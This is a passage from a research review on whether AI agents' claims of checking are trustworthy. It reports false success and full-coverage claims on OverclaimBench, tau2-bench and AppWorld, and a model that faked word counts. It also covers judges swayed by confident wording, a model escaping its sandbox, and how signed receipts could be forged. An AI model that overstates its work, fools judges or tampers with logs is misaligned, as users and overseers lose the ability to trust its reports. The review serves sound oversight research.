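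Another test had two reviewers judge each of 46 false answers that agents had written themselves. The test varied the question and the evidence, and the table shows how many of the 92 verdicts accepted the false answer.

| Question to the reviewer | Tool output only | Tool output and the missing facts |
|---|---|---|
| Is the answer supported? | 88 | 56 |
| Is the answer correct? | 90 | 0 |

The reviewers could recognise these errors only when they were given the missing facts and asked about correctness, so a complete transcript is not always enough to judge a check. Biome's clean-looking summary line is another example. Someone has to compare the output with what the tool did, which may mean reading the tool's code.

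Jeffries chose the cases because of known defects in a single system, so the numbers don't show how common such defects are. Each agent also got one tool result and one chance to answer, whereas an agent in normal use could search again.

### How often a written recheck finds an error

When a model rechecks its reasoning without a tool, it gets no new outside evidence, so the recheck can help only by exposing a mistake in what the model has already written. Long and colleagues found that 85–95% of the rechecks they examined only confirmed the earlier step. Models reflected on their work most often in the easier MATH500 set, and in Qwen3-8B's traces, rechecks made up a larger share of that reflection on the easier sets than on the harder ones.

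The share of useful rechecks is uncertain, though. Later in the study, the researchers collected about 10,000 rechecks from other competition problems and had GPT-5 judge these too. About 30% had found or corrected an error, two to six times the share in the first analysis. Some of the gap may be because the problems were different and the researchers discarded unclear cases from this collection.

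Rechecks can be worth doing even if they usually confirm the earlier result. Long and colleagues measured their value by preventing them. Whenever a small classifier detected that a model was starting a recheck, their software inserted a sentence saying that the result needed no further checking, and the model normally moved on. In a selective version, the software did this only if at least about 80% of the 30 most similar past rechecks had been unnecessary. The table gives average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems.

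| Model | No intervention | All detected rechecks suppressed | Selective suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 81.0% | 79.6% | 81.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 66.7% | 64.2% | 65.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 82.9% | 81.2% | 83.5% |

Suppressing every detected recheck shortened the traces by 11–13% and lowered accuracy by 1.4 to 2.5 points, so the rechecks helped somewhat. Selective suppression shortened the traces by 8–9% with almost no loss of accuracy on average. Changes in accuracy on individual problem sets ranged from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 4.2, so small differences between the averages may be noise. The largest reduction in length, 20.3%, came from suppressing every recheck. The paper's abstract gives this figure as the selective method's result, but that method's largest reduction was 16.8%.

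This experiment nearly separates the effect of the check from the effect of the phrase announcing it. The software removed the check after the model had already written something like "let me check", so the phrase remained. The loss of accuracy therefore came from the missing check or from the inserted sentence, which presented results as correct even when they were wrong.

Other work suggests that some rechecks matter. *ARBOR* (2026) points out that methods for cutting repeated reasoning assume the repeated text is useless, without testing that assumption for each step. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) looked at cases in which a model checked a step and explicitly corrected it. Before correction, 64% of the steps were correct, and afterward 84% were. Of the corrected versions, 20% fed into a correct final answer, compared with 5% of the originals. The sample includes only rechecks that led to a correction,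 so these figures don't describe rechecks in general.

### Altering a step to see whether the answer moves

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, used an editing method like that of Somov and colleagues on single steps of ordinary reasoning, including self-checks. They slightly changed the numbers in a step, had the model answer at once, and measured how much the probability of its original answer changed. They did this twice for each step, first with the earlier steps intact and then with the numbers in those steps altered too. If the two changes in probability are E₁ and E₂, the step's score is

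(|E₁| + |E₂|) ÷ 2.

The second measurement is important for self-checks because a self-check can correct the answer when an earlier step is wrong, even if it has little effect when the earlier steps are intact. Suppose the probability is 0.98 with a correct self-check and 0.97 with an altered one when the earlier steps are intact, but 0.60 and 0.20 when they contain errors. The score is then (0.01 + 0.40) ÷ 2, or about 0.2.

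Many steps scored close to zero on both measurements. On competition mathematics, nearly 60% of the steps by Qwen3.6-35B and about 35% of those by the much larger Kimi-K2.6 scored 0.005 or less. Zhao and colleagues call such steps decorative. Most were intermediate calculations, but some were self-checks. In these cases, a model with errors in its earlier steps could write "let me verify", carry out a correct check, and still give the wrong answer because it didn't use the result.

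Steering suggests that the model could have used some of these self-checks. The researchers took the difference between high-scoring and low-scoring steps as a steering vector and applied it to self-checks that the model had ignored. At the best layer, this recovered the right answer in about 51% of cases. The researchers don't report how often models ignore a correct self-check in normal use, when nobody has put errors into the earlier steps. A step can also score low because other steps carry the same information, rather than because it is a pretence.

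There is also direct evidence that self-checking can be a real computation rather than only a habit of wording. In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on one kind of number puzzle. They could disable its self-verification by switching off as few as three attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in the text to another. They found similar components in a general reasoning model, but the experiment itself was on the model trained for a single task.

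Checks may matter least once the model has settled on an answer. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) read the probability of the correct answer from nine models' activations after each step. The models often kept writing deliberative text after this probability had stopped changing. In the 314 traces with such text, the answer never changed during it. This is partly true by definition, because the researchers selected steps where the probability hardly moved.

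Li and colleagues' interventions are better evidence. Replacing the text of these steps left final accuracy essentially unchanged, while replacing neighbouring or random steps lowered it more. However, the method tracks only the probability of the correct answer, so it can't detect when a model has settled on a wrong one, which is when a recheck would be most useful. The results therefore show mainly that rechecking a correct answer seldom matters.

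Irrelevant text in the prompt can make a model less likely to recheck its work. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) removed the last 64 tokens from nearly finished reasoning and had the model write them again, with or without a long stretch of irrelevant text in the prompt. With the irrelevant text, the model ended its reasoning within those tokens 46% of the time, compared with 21% without it, and wrote words such as "wait" and "but" less often. The reasoning up to that point was identical, so differences in the earlier reasoning can't explain why the model rechecked less.

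## How much a reader should infer from a claim of checking

A user who reads "I checked every file" often has nothing to go on but the sentence. How far to believe it depends on two quantities. One is how often the agent does the check at all. The other is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the sentence is when the agent did the check than when it did not:

likelihood ratio = P(claim | check done) ÷ P(claim | check not done).

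Bayes' rule combines the two. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after the claim = odds before the claim × likelihood ratio.

Suppose an agent runs the tests on half of its tasks, so the odds that it ran them on a given task are 1:1. It writes "I ran the tests" on 90% of the tasks where it ran them and on 30% of those where it did not. The likelihood ratio is 90/30, or 3, so the claim raises the odds to 3:1 and is true 75% of the time. If the same agent ran the tests on 90% of its tasks, the claim would raise the odds from 9:1 to 27:1 and be true 96% of the time. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, however confident the wording, and a ratio below 1 lowers them.

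### Claims to have read everything

OverclaimBench, the file-review test, supplies real counts. Of its 1,140 runs, Smyth and colleagues found 366 in which the agent had touched every file and 774 in which it had not. Agents falsely claimed full coverage in 409 of the incomplete runs, or 52.8%. Nobody counted the claims in the complete runs, because the judge read only the incomplete ones. The most generous assumption is that all 366 made the claim. The likelihood ratio is then 1 ÷ 0.528, or about 1.9, and

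(366 ÷ 774) × 1.9 ≈ 0.9,

which is a probability of 47%. Counting gives the same answer, since 366 of 775 claims would be true. So the claim raises the probability of a complete review from 32% to at most 47%. It counts in favour of a complete review and is still false more often than true.

The real figure is probably lower, because some agents that read everything don't mention it. In one security audit, GPT-5.6-luna read every line of all 100 files but listed only the areas it had covered. If half of the complete runs made the claim, the likelihood ratio would be about 0.95, and a reader could infer practically nothing from it. Touching every file is also a lenient standard. Only 19.3% of runs, about 220, read every line that appeared in only one of the files. The ceiling for a claim to have read everything in full is therefore 220 ÷ (220 + 409), or 35%.

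The ceiling ranges from 0% to 69% across models. Gemini 3.1 Pro never touched every file, so all 22 of its claims were false. Grok-4.6 has the highest ceiling because it made only 8 false claims and completed 18 reviews.

In Smyth and colleagues' experiment, requiring subagents made claims of full coverage more believable, mainly because the models completed more reviews. When subagents were forbidden, six models completed 258 of 600 reviews and falsely claimed full coverage in 207, so at most 55% of their claims were true. When subagents were compulsory, the models completed 405 reviews and made 98 false claims, so at most 81% were true. The highest possible likelihood ratio rose only from 1.7 to 2.0.

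### Claims of success in customer service

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied a broader claim, that a task is complete. The main data come from 9,876 runs by eight models on tau2-bench, where an agent handles requests from a simulated customer of an airline, a shop or a telecoms company. A program compares the final state of the system with the state the task called for. Of these runs, 8,146 passed and 1,730 failed.

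To find false successes, Advani searched the closing messages of the failed runs for two sets of phrases. The first set contains phrases that signal completion, such as "successfully", "has been" and "you're all set". The second contains phrases that admit failure or hand the user over, such as "I cannot" or "transferring you to a human". Advani counted a failed run as a false success if its message matched only the first set, which happened in 616 cases (36%). Another 753 matched only the second set and counted as honest failures. The remaining 361 matched both or neither.

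The first set is so broad that an agent that truthfully reported one change and forgot another could match it by using the words "has been". But a human annotator who read 200 of the runs agreed with the labels 91.5% of the time, so the labels are accurate enough for rough calculations.

The next table applies the OverclaimBench calculation to these runs. Its last column gives the result if only half of the successful runs contained such a claim.

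| Setting | Succeeded or complete | Failed or incomplete | False claims | Highest likelihood ratio | Highest share of claims that are true | Share if half of the successes claim it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OverclaimBench | 366 | 774 | 409 | 1.9 | 47% | 31% |
| Airline | 1,404 | 393 | about 177 | 2.2 | 89% | 80% |
| Retail | 3,134 | 895 | about 421 | 2.1 | 88% | 79% |
| Telecom | 3,608 | 442 | 15 | 29 | 99.6% | 99.2% |

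These are again upper bounds, because Advani searched for the phrases only in failed runs. Searching the 8,146 successful runs for the same phrases would give the actual values.

A confident closing message from the airline agents deserves far more trust than a claim of full coverage in OverclaimBench because the airline agents succeeded much more often. The likelihood ratios are nearly the same. Multiplying the airline agents' odds of success (1,404 ÷ 393, or about 3.6) by OverclaimBench's ratio of 1.9 gives an 87% probability of success, almost the airline figure. Reports of success on small coding tasks probably also deserve more trust. In the coding scenarios that Parikh ran, most combinations of model and software never reported the job as done after taking a shortcut.

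The telecom agents also differ in the likelihood ratio, since only 3% of their failures were false successes. In these tasks the simulated customer can also act on the system and see its state, so it can easily expose a false claim. Advani suggests that this second party reduces false claims, but treats this as a hypothesis because only one domain has this setup and it may differ in other ways. One difference may be how well the chosen phrases fit, since several are about refunds, bookings and orders, which suit airlines and shops better than phone repairs. If agents seldom used the phrases in successful telecom runs either, the likelihood ratio would be well below 29. Trust in a claim would still be high, because even if agents made the claim in only a tenth of their successful runs, 96% of the claims would be true.

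The average also combines very different rates for individual models. False successes made up 13% of GPT-5.2's failures and 79% of Qwen3-Max-Thinking's. Qwen3-Max-Thinking's reasoning traces tended to contain arguments that the requested action should have worked, rather than checks of whether it had.

### A claim that an agent records as "success" or "fail"

Advani's second data set does not rely on phrase-matching. It comes from AppWorld, where agents built on older models such as GPT-4o use simulated apps for email, shopping and payments, and can finish by writing either "success" or "fail" to a database. Separate tests determine whether the task was done. Two of the four agent designs never wrote "fail". Any status they wrote was therefore "success", which gives no evidence about whether the task was done, and the likelihood ratio is exactly 1.

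The other two designs wrote "success" 2,014 times and "fail" 454 times. Of the 1,879 runs that failed, 1,425 (75.8%) were marked "success", so only 589 of the 2,014 success claims (29%) were true. This is the actual share, not a ceiling, because the count includes both successful and failed runs. Successful runs were only 1.3 times as likely as failed runs to be marked "success" (the likelihood ratio), so the claim was barely informative.

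By contrast, all 454 agents that wrote "fail" had failed. *AgentSWE* (2026), a test of whether coding agents can build other agents, found the same asymmetry in a small sample. All nine reports that the record didn't support were claims of completion, and the record contradicted none of the 21 reports of partial completion or failure. A reader can therefore generally believe an agent that admits it fell short.

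### Model judges and simple classifiers

Many developers use a second language model to judge whether an agent succeeded. Advani tested five such judges on about 300 of the tau2-bench runs, using five prompts, and measured how well they separated false successes from real ones. The best AUROC was 0.640, not far above chance. Giving the judges the full task specification, including the expected actions, did not help.

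Advani's explanation is that confident wording swayed the judges. Three judges rated failed runs that ended with a confident message as more complete than failed runs that ended with an admission of failure, by 0.27 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a more direct test, GPT-4o rewrote only the closing messages of honest failures so that they claimed success. Two judges each changed their verdict in 11 of 45 cases, although the tool calls were identical.

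The judges were apparently also poor at working out from the record what the agent had done, so wording can't be the whole explanation. When Advani removed the closing message, four of the five judges improved, but only slightly. When he removed everything the agent had written and left the customer's requests and the tool results, the best judge still reached only 0.605.

Much simpler programs did better. One type counts words and pairs of words in the text, gives more weight to the distinctive ones, and learns from labelled runs which of them go with false success. On tasks outside its training data, it reached an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85. AppWorld runs have no closing message, so Advani used the sequence of app calls instead of words and reached 0.95. A typical false success there was a run that kept reading data and then reported success without changing anything.

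Two of the comparisons between judges and classifiers are weaker than they look. The AppWorld classifier separated false successes from honest failures, a task on which the judges scored at most 0.54. But the judges were asked a different question, whether the agent had completed its task, and every run in their test had failed. A perfect judge would have answered no every time and scored about 0.5.

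Advani also reports that, when each method flagged a tenth of the runs for human review, the tau2-bench classifier caught 72% of the false successes and the best judge caught 13%. But the precision figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the runs in the classifier's test and about 45% in the judge's, so even a perfect judge could have caught only about 22% of them by flagging a tenth of its runs. The AUROC comparison on tau2-bench doesn't have this problem, because AUROC doesn't depend on how common false successes are.

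Stronger judges that compare claims with the record do much better. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra 409 real reports along with the agents' earlier actions. When they asked it only to find unfaithful claims, it caught 59.7% of them and wrongly flagged 4.2% of the faithful ones, so a flag had a likelihood ratio of about 14. When they told it to compare each claim in turn with the records, using their list of common errors, it caught 87.0% and wrongly flagged 2.2%, for a ratio of about 39. The researchers acknowledge that the detector and their annotations may share some errors. Still, a flag from this kind of judge is far more informative than the agent's claim was in either of the studies above.

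A judge can also err in the agent's favour when it has the log, as happened in the failed validation by Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich.

### Wording that misleads a reader and informs a classifier

The same words can mislead a judge and help a classifier because the two use them differently. A reader who takes "your refund has been processed" at face value treats it as evidence of a refund. A classifier gives each word whatever weight fits the known outcomes, regardless of what the word means. Expressions of doubt are used this way in the hedge-to-verify ratio.

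The two also make different comparisons. Suppose the word "successfully" appears in 60% of real successes, 90% of false successes and no honest failures, and that half of all failures are false successes. It then appears in 45% of failures overall, so its likelihood ratio in favour of success is 60 ÷ 45, or 1.3, but only because agents that admit failure don't use it. Among runs that end with a claim of success, the ratio is 60 ÷ 90, or 0.67, so the word counts against success. A reader who already knows that the agent claims success learns nothing from the claim being repeated, and in this example the word should make them a little more doubtful.

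The example also shows why readers should interpret Advani's result for tau2-bench cautiously. A false success had to contain the completion phrases to get its label, while a real success could have any wording. A classifier could therefore score well just by detecting those phrases.

Advani offers three replies. Removing the 30 most important words and phrases lowered the AUROC by only 0.001. Training on everything except the closing message gave an AUROC of 0.924, compared with 0.934 for the closing message alone. In AppWorld, the labels don't come from wording.

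None of these settles the question. The 30 features carried only 22% of the classifier's total weight, and other completion phrases remained. The scores of 0.924 and 0.934 apparently come from a test in which the same tasks appeared in training, so the classifier may have learned which tasks usually fail. Separating the tasks lowered one classifier's score from 0.940 to 0.825. AppWorld has no shared vocabulary, but it leaves out the real successes. A better control would compare false successes only with real successes whose closing messages match the same phrases. Readers need the same comparison, because they have a confident message and want to know whether it is true.

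The classifier performs poorly in settings it wasn't trained on. When trained on airline runs and tested on retail ones, or the reverse, it averaged between 0.67 and 0.70. With 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new setting, the simplest version recovered to 0.83. A person without such examples can't easily copy what the classifier does, because the useful cues differ from one kind of work to another.

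### How checking phrases affect people

Nobody appears to have published an experiment on whether "I double-checked this" makes people trust an answer more. Researchers could easily run one by showing people the same answers with and without the sentence, making some of the answers wrong, and measuring how often people accept them. Existing experiments vary other things, such as tone, explanations or sources.

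The closest study, *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025), showed each of 800 people one model's judgement of a moral situation, with its reasoning. Some of the reasoning was sound, and some had a missing step, a contradiction or an invented detail. The researchers also varied the tone with words such as "perhaps" or "definitely".

A confident tone made people less likely to report an error. It multiplied the odds of a report by an estimated factor of about 0.61, so someone who would otherwise have reported an error half the time would do so about 38% of the time. This estimate combines sound and flawed reasoning, so part of the effect may be fewer false alarms. Tone made no clear difference to how much people agreed with the judgement or said they trusted the system, which suggests that asking users whether they trust a model would miss the effect.

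People were also much worse at noticing a missing step than a contradiction. They reported an error in 69.0% of the explanations with a contradiction, 39.4% of those with a missing step, and 15.5% of the sound ones. A skipped check is a missing step, so a reader is unlikely to notice that it is missing without help.

Other experiments suggest that people are more likely to accept an answer, right or wrong, when the text around it makes it look well supported. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), a preregistered experiment with 308 people, found that explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers, while sources reduced reliance on incorrect ones. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), an explanation written by a model led people to trust the AI more and to miss errors. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human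 Knowledge* (2025), people had been told that the AI lacked a crucial piece of information, but seeing its reasoning still raised their agreement with it from 77.3% to about 81.5%. A brief version of the reasoning worked as well as a long one. A one-line claim of checking might have the same effect, although it gives the reader no argument to follow.

Some people read a list of sources as a claim of checking. Several participants in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) took one as a sign that the AI had actively gathered evidence. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) found that citations made answers seem more trustworthy, but that people who opened them tended to trust the answers less. The citations may have disappointed them, or people who already had doubts may have been more likely to look.

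Some evidence points the other way. In *ReTrace* (2025), a small study of ways to display reasoning, some participants became more doubtful after seeing a model check itself repeatedly. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) examined 368,644 exchanges from real conversations in which a user replied to a checkable answer, and found no sign that talk of evidence made users less likely to question answers. The study classified 31.9% of the answers as appealing to research, experts or some other authority, though an audit suggests that about a third of these classifications were wrong. Only 1.33% of the answers gave a web address. Users were more likely to question or dispute the answers that appealed to an authority, but this is only a correlation, and contentious questions may prompt both the appeals and the disputes.

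Better displays don't necessarily help people judge an agent's work more accurately. In the last of three user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new interface showed an agent's assumptions and the task's requirements. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate.

### What silence supports

If a report contains no checking phrase, a reader can infer very little about whether the review was complete. In OverclaimBench, 213 of the 774 incomplete runs neither claimed full coverage nor admitted a gap. The number of the 366 complete runs that did the same is unknown. If all of them did, the absence of both statements would raise the probability of a complete review from 32% to 63%, and if none did, it would rule out a complete review. The rest of a report's wording helps little, since GPT-5.6-terra described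 its security audit in much the same way as GPT-5.6-luna but had skipped 25 of the 100 files.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that reports from ordinary coding sessions leave out most actions, so the omission of a particular action is weak evidence that it didn't happen. Suppose an agent mentions a tenth of the checks it makes and never invents one. Not mentioning a check then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9, which lowers the probability that the agent made the check from 50% to 47%. Agents probably mention running tests more often than opening files. If an agent reported nine tenths of its test runs, not mentioning one would lower the same 50% to 9%, so a reader who knows which checks an agent usually reports can learn something when one is missing.

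How much a reader can infer from a message that does not mention tests depends on how often the agent skips them. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Claude Code and Codex always ran the tests before their final message, so a final message that did not mention the tests still came after a test run.

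## What makes claims of checking more reliable

To make claims such as "I checked every file" more reliable for users, a developer can try to change the model so that it checks more often or discloses when it hasn't checked. The developer can instead compare the model's claims with a record that the model did not write. One risk of changing the model is that it may make fewer false claims by reporting less about its work.

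### Teaching GPT-4.1 to derive as well as compute

Fatahi Bayat and colleagues tried two remedies for tool-induced myopia on GPT-4.1. The simpler one adds a sentence after each problem, telling the model to treat code and its results "only as helpful hints" and to derive the solution mathematically.

The other remedy is direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers to the same question, one chosen and one rejected. For each pair, let a be the logarithm of the factor by which training has changed the probability of the chosen answer, and let b be the same for the rejected answer. Training tries to reduce

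−log σ(β(a − b)),

where β is a setting, here 0.5. The expression gets smaller as the chosen answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one.

GPT-4.1 wrote the chosen solutions with the extra sentence in its prompt. To make the rejected ones, the researchers had GPT-4.1 rewrite the two longest passages that followed code in each chosen solution to rely on the code's output and skip steps of the derivation. The code stayed the same, and the researchers kept only rewrites with the same intermediate and final results. They also used only pairs in which both solutions were correct, so the model could not learn to prefer the chosen solution for its answer. For the six-integers problem, both solutions in a pair might contain the same script, followed in the chosen one by the missing inequality and in the rejected one by a remark that the search found only three sets.

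All figures in the table are percentages.

| Version of GPT-4.1 | Final accuracy | Miss rate | Comparisons won against the untreated version with the interpreter | Step-level score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No interpreter | 24.6 | 48.1 | 54.4 | 88.6 |
| Interpreter, untreated | 27.0 | 49.9 | – | 85.9 |
| Interpreter and extra sentence | 25.1 | 49.4 | 52.7 | 82.9 |
| Interpreter and preference training | 27.6 | 46.6 | 58.2 | 83.3 |

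With the extra sentence, the model won 52.7% of its comparisons with the untreated model, and with the training it won 58.2%. A remedy with no effect would win about half, so the gains are 2.7 and 8.2 points. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues describe the extra sentence as raising the win rate from 45.6% to 52.7%, but the 45.6% is the untreated model's win rate against the version without an interpreter. Only problems that both versions solved count, at most about 250 for the extra sentence and 270 for the training, so the margin of error is around six points. The advantage of the extra sentence could easily be due to chance. The sentence also lowered accuracy by 1.9 points, and removing the interpreter did about as well in the comparisons.

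Preference training did better. It lowered the miss rate below that of the model without tools and did not reduce accuracy. But both remedies lowered the step-level score below the untreated model's. The scorer is known to be unreliable on long solutions, so fuller derivations may have lowered the score without being worse, but they also give a model more chances to make a mistake.

The instructions for rewriting the rejected solutions suggested wording such as "a straightforward numerical check shows that...", so these phrases were probably more common in the rejected solutions than in the chosen ones. GPT-4.1 could have learned partly to avoid the wording while still skipping the derivation, so that it would substitute something else without saying so. The training formula allows this because it rewards making the rejected text less likely even if the chosen text becomes no more likely.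 The lower miss rate suggests that the model learned more than a change of wording, but the researchers don't report how often the trained model used such phrases. It would be safer to include the phrases equally often in the chosen and rejected solutions.

### Rewarding admissions

OpenAI's reward for admitting that a task was impossible did not stop the later GPT-5.6 models from misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete OverclaimBench reviews. By Smyth and colleagues' counts, the other nine models misled in 75.1% of theirs (417 of 555). The reward may still have had an effect, since nobody has tested the GPT-5.6 models with and without it. Admitting failure may be harder on a long task than on an impossible one, because a model with a missing tool has a good excuse, while one that skipped 85 files has to admit that it could have read them. A grader that scores a finished review above an admission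 would also push the model towards claiming that it finished.

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to reward a model's answer separately from its report on that answer. After the model answers, it receives a message requesting a "confession", which lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any doubtful decisions. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty, and that score never affects the reward for the answer. Four OpenAI researchers, quoted by Willison (2026), compare this to an "anonymous tip line" on which the model can report itself and still keep its reward for the original misbehaviour.

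One of OpenAI's examples includes a false claim of checking. A user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model reasoned that exact counts were hard and that it should approximate. It then wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, as if it had counted. In the printed version, the first three sentences have 11, 19 and 20 words. In its confession, the model reported that it had not met the word-count requirement.

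OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess it in 4.4% of all responses. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the model broke instructions. If it did so in 20% of its responses, for example, it would have left 22% of those failures unconfessed (4.4 ÷ 20).

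Another experiment used a weak grader, which the model could fool, to score both answers and confessions. The answers got worse as the model learned to exploit the grader, but the confessions became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly all its failures. OpenAI suggests that a true account backed by evidence is easier to write than a false one that would convince the grader. This seems plausible when the grader expects details, but it's less clear for a claim such as "I read all 240 proofs", which is just as easy to write when it is false.

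OpenAI trained these confessions on a small scale, and they reveal misbehaviour without preventing it. The model apparently had not recognised most of the failures it did not confess, because the instructions were ambiguous or it didn't notice a mistake. A confession would probably not have revealed the mistake of the agent that misread Biome's summary line. Confessions should be better at revealing unread files, since the agent's context shows which files it opened. Greenblatt's agents usually admitted that their work was unfinished when he asked, which also suggests that a separate question can reveal what a report omits. Researchers could test this by asking for a confession after each OverclaimBench review and comparing it with the transcript.

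### Matching a claim to a receipt

A confession is still the model's own account. When outside software records the tool calls, a reader can check a claim against the record without relying on the model, much as the simulated telecom customers could see the state of the system themselves.

Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, describes a system that does this automatically. Suppose a user asks whether Alice has sent any emails:

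1. The model requests a search, and the software that runs the agent carries it out.
2. The software stores a receipt with the tool's name, the time, the number of results and a few facts, such as the senders' names. The receipt also contains hashes of the input and output. A hash is a short code calculated from a text, and even a small change to the text produces a different code.
3. The software signs the receipt with a secret key that the model never sees.
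4. The model receives the search results and the receipt's number. In its answer, it labels each claim with a type and the receipt that supports it.
5. A checking program looks up the receipt, verifies the signature and compares the claim with the recorded facts.

The claim "Alice sent you 3 emails" passes if the receipt records three results, and "I found no emails" passes only if it records none. "Alice seems worried" is an inference, so the program only confirms that the emails it is based on exist. If the model cites a search that never ran, the program finds no receipt for it.

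Basu tested the system on 1,800 artificial responses in four languages. Of these, 600 were correct and 1,200 contained an inserted error, with six kinds of error used equally often.

| Inserted error | Share caught |
|---|---|
| A tool call that never happened | 94.2% |
| A false claim that nothing was found | 91.3% |
| A wrong fact | 89.1% |
| A wrong count | 87.6% |
| An inference presented as tool output | 82.3% |
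| A source that the model never opened | 78.4% |

These rates average 87%, although Basu gives an overall figure of 91%. The system wrongly flagged 4% of the correct responses and added about 12 milliseconds to each response. The best alternative, a classifier based on features of the response, caught 68% and wrongly flagged 10%. If only 2% of responses contained an error, even a 4% rate of false alarms would make about two thirds of the flags wrong.

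The system missed some invented calls, which is odd because a search for a receipt that doesn't exist should always fail. The misses presumably happen earlier, when the software works out which call a sentence refers to. The labels help with this, but models supplied them only 85–92% of the time. The test results are probably also better than they would be in real use, because Basu inserted the kinds of error the system was built to catch. Yang and colleagues found that most of the false claims users caught in real coding sessions overstated success. A receipt can be valid even when the claim overstates success, as it would have been for the plugin test with a mock client.

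*Epistemic Guard* (2026) proposes a stricter version that holds back a reply until its claims about changes match receipts from the current turn. An agent then could not support "I sent the email" with the receipt for an email it sent yesterday. The receipts also distinguish a call that the software rejected before running it from one that ran and failed. This matters because an agent might report a failed test run when the tests never started.

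### Keeping the record out of the agent's reach

Basu acknowledges that anyone who obtains the secret key can forge receipts. This is a practical concern for agents that can open files and run code. Anthropic reports that an outside tester saw its Mythos 5.1 model exploit a flaw in its sandbox (the isolated environment it was running in) to read files outside the sandbox. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity, but if one of those files had contained a signing key, the model could have used it to forge receipts. A log is evidence of what an agent did only if the agent can't alter it, so both the log and the key must be kept where the agent can't reach them.

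The signature also has to cover the facts that the checking program uses. In Basu's printed receipt, the signature covers the receipt's number, the tool's name, the time and the two hashes, but not the count of results or the extracted facts. If the signature is computed as printed, someone with access to the stored receipts could change the count from 3 to 5 without invalidating the signature, although Basu writes that such a change would invalidate it. The program could still catch the change by recounting the results in the original output, because the signature covers that output's hash.

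An unaltered record can also be matched to the wrong claim. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that sent out a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy". The health check did pass, but it was of an older version, and the new one had not yet started.

In *Actions with Receipts*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested how well different records expose such swaps by moving claims, sources and runs from one record to another and counting how many swaps a program detected. When the record stored citations and the log of calls separately, the program caught only 18.0% of swapped claims. Giving both the same run number raised this to 22.7%. Their own receipt uses one hash of the exact words of the claim, the source passage and the sequence of calls, so changing any of them changes the hash. With it, the program caught 99.2% of swapped claims and 1,275 of 1,280 swaps of all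 kinds. Even this receipt wouldn't guarantee an accurate report of the health check, because someone would still have to compare the recorded version with the one the user cares about.

Hu and colleagues treat whether a record is intact separately from whether it supports the claim, because an intact record can still fail to support it. Their program rejected all 144 records they had tampered with, but it also accepted all 16 claims that shared the source's words without having its support. It accepts a claim if at least half of the claim's words appear in the source. By that rule, "the tests did pass" would support the claim "the tests did not pass", since it contains four of the claim's five words. A stricter rule that looked for conflicts still accepted 7.3% of unsupported claims, and 9.4% when they were of a kind it hadn't been built for. The system also relies on the recording software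 to write true entries, because a hash protects false entries as well as true ones.

A log can show that a tool call was made but not that the check was adequate, and the agent often writes the test whose output is logged. In the leap-year example, a signed receipt would correctly record that a script printed "4 passed", even though the script never compared the results with the right answers. Matching claims to calls can therefore catch invented checks and some false accounts of what a check covered. Except in artificial cases such as Bronder's tables, someone still has to judge whether the check was adequate.

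### From a claim to its evidence

*LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes software intended to make this judgement easier for people. It runs alongside an agent and copies the transcript. A model then groups the records into steps and links them with labels such as "produces", "checked by" and "supports". A reviewer can start from a claim in the final report and follow the links back to the files, commands and tests behind it.

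In one demonstration, an agent added a function to NetworkX, a Python library for working with networks, to find a shortest route through given points in order. After the first version passed its tests, the agent looked up how similar functions handle missing points, added a safeguard and wrote another test. Its final report mentioned only one passing run, but the graph showed that the first run had tested the order of the points and the later test had covered the safeguard. Readers need this detail to know what "the tests pass" covers.

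Kim and colleagues present two such demonstrations but do not measure accuracy. The transcript is a direct copy, but the model that draws the links can miss or invent connections, so the software lets reviewers open the original records. Kim and colleagues also didn't test whether the graph helps people find more errors. This is worth testing because the new interface in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* did not make people meaningfully more accurate.

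Yang and colleagues gave this work to FaithDetector, a version of GPT-6 Astra that uses their list of common errors. It gives a verdict on each claim, with the evidence, and caught 87.0% of unfaithful claims. Of the claims it flagged, 90.9% were unfaithful, compared with 78.8% for GPT-6 Astra without the list. The two versions also differed in output format, so the list may not explain the whole improvement.

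In one report, an agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more entries as the user moves down the page, but the code loaded them when the user pressed a button. FaithDetector detected the difference, and the simpler version didn't. In another case, FaithDetector was too strict. An agent said that installing a package had created a certain file, as it normally does. The file had not existed before and the installation had succeeded, but FaithDetector flagged the claim because the agent had not looked for the file afterwards.

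Such a detector uses only records from before the report, so it could run before the user sees the report, which might save some work. When users challenged a false or unsupported claim, dealing with it took a median of three more user messages and 5.6 minutes of recorded agent time. Some of that effort went into finishing or repairing the work, which would have been necessary anyway.

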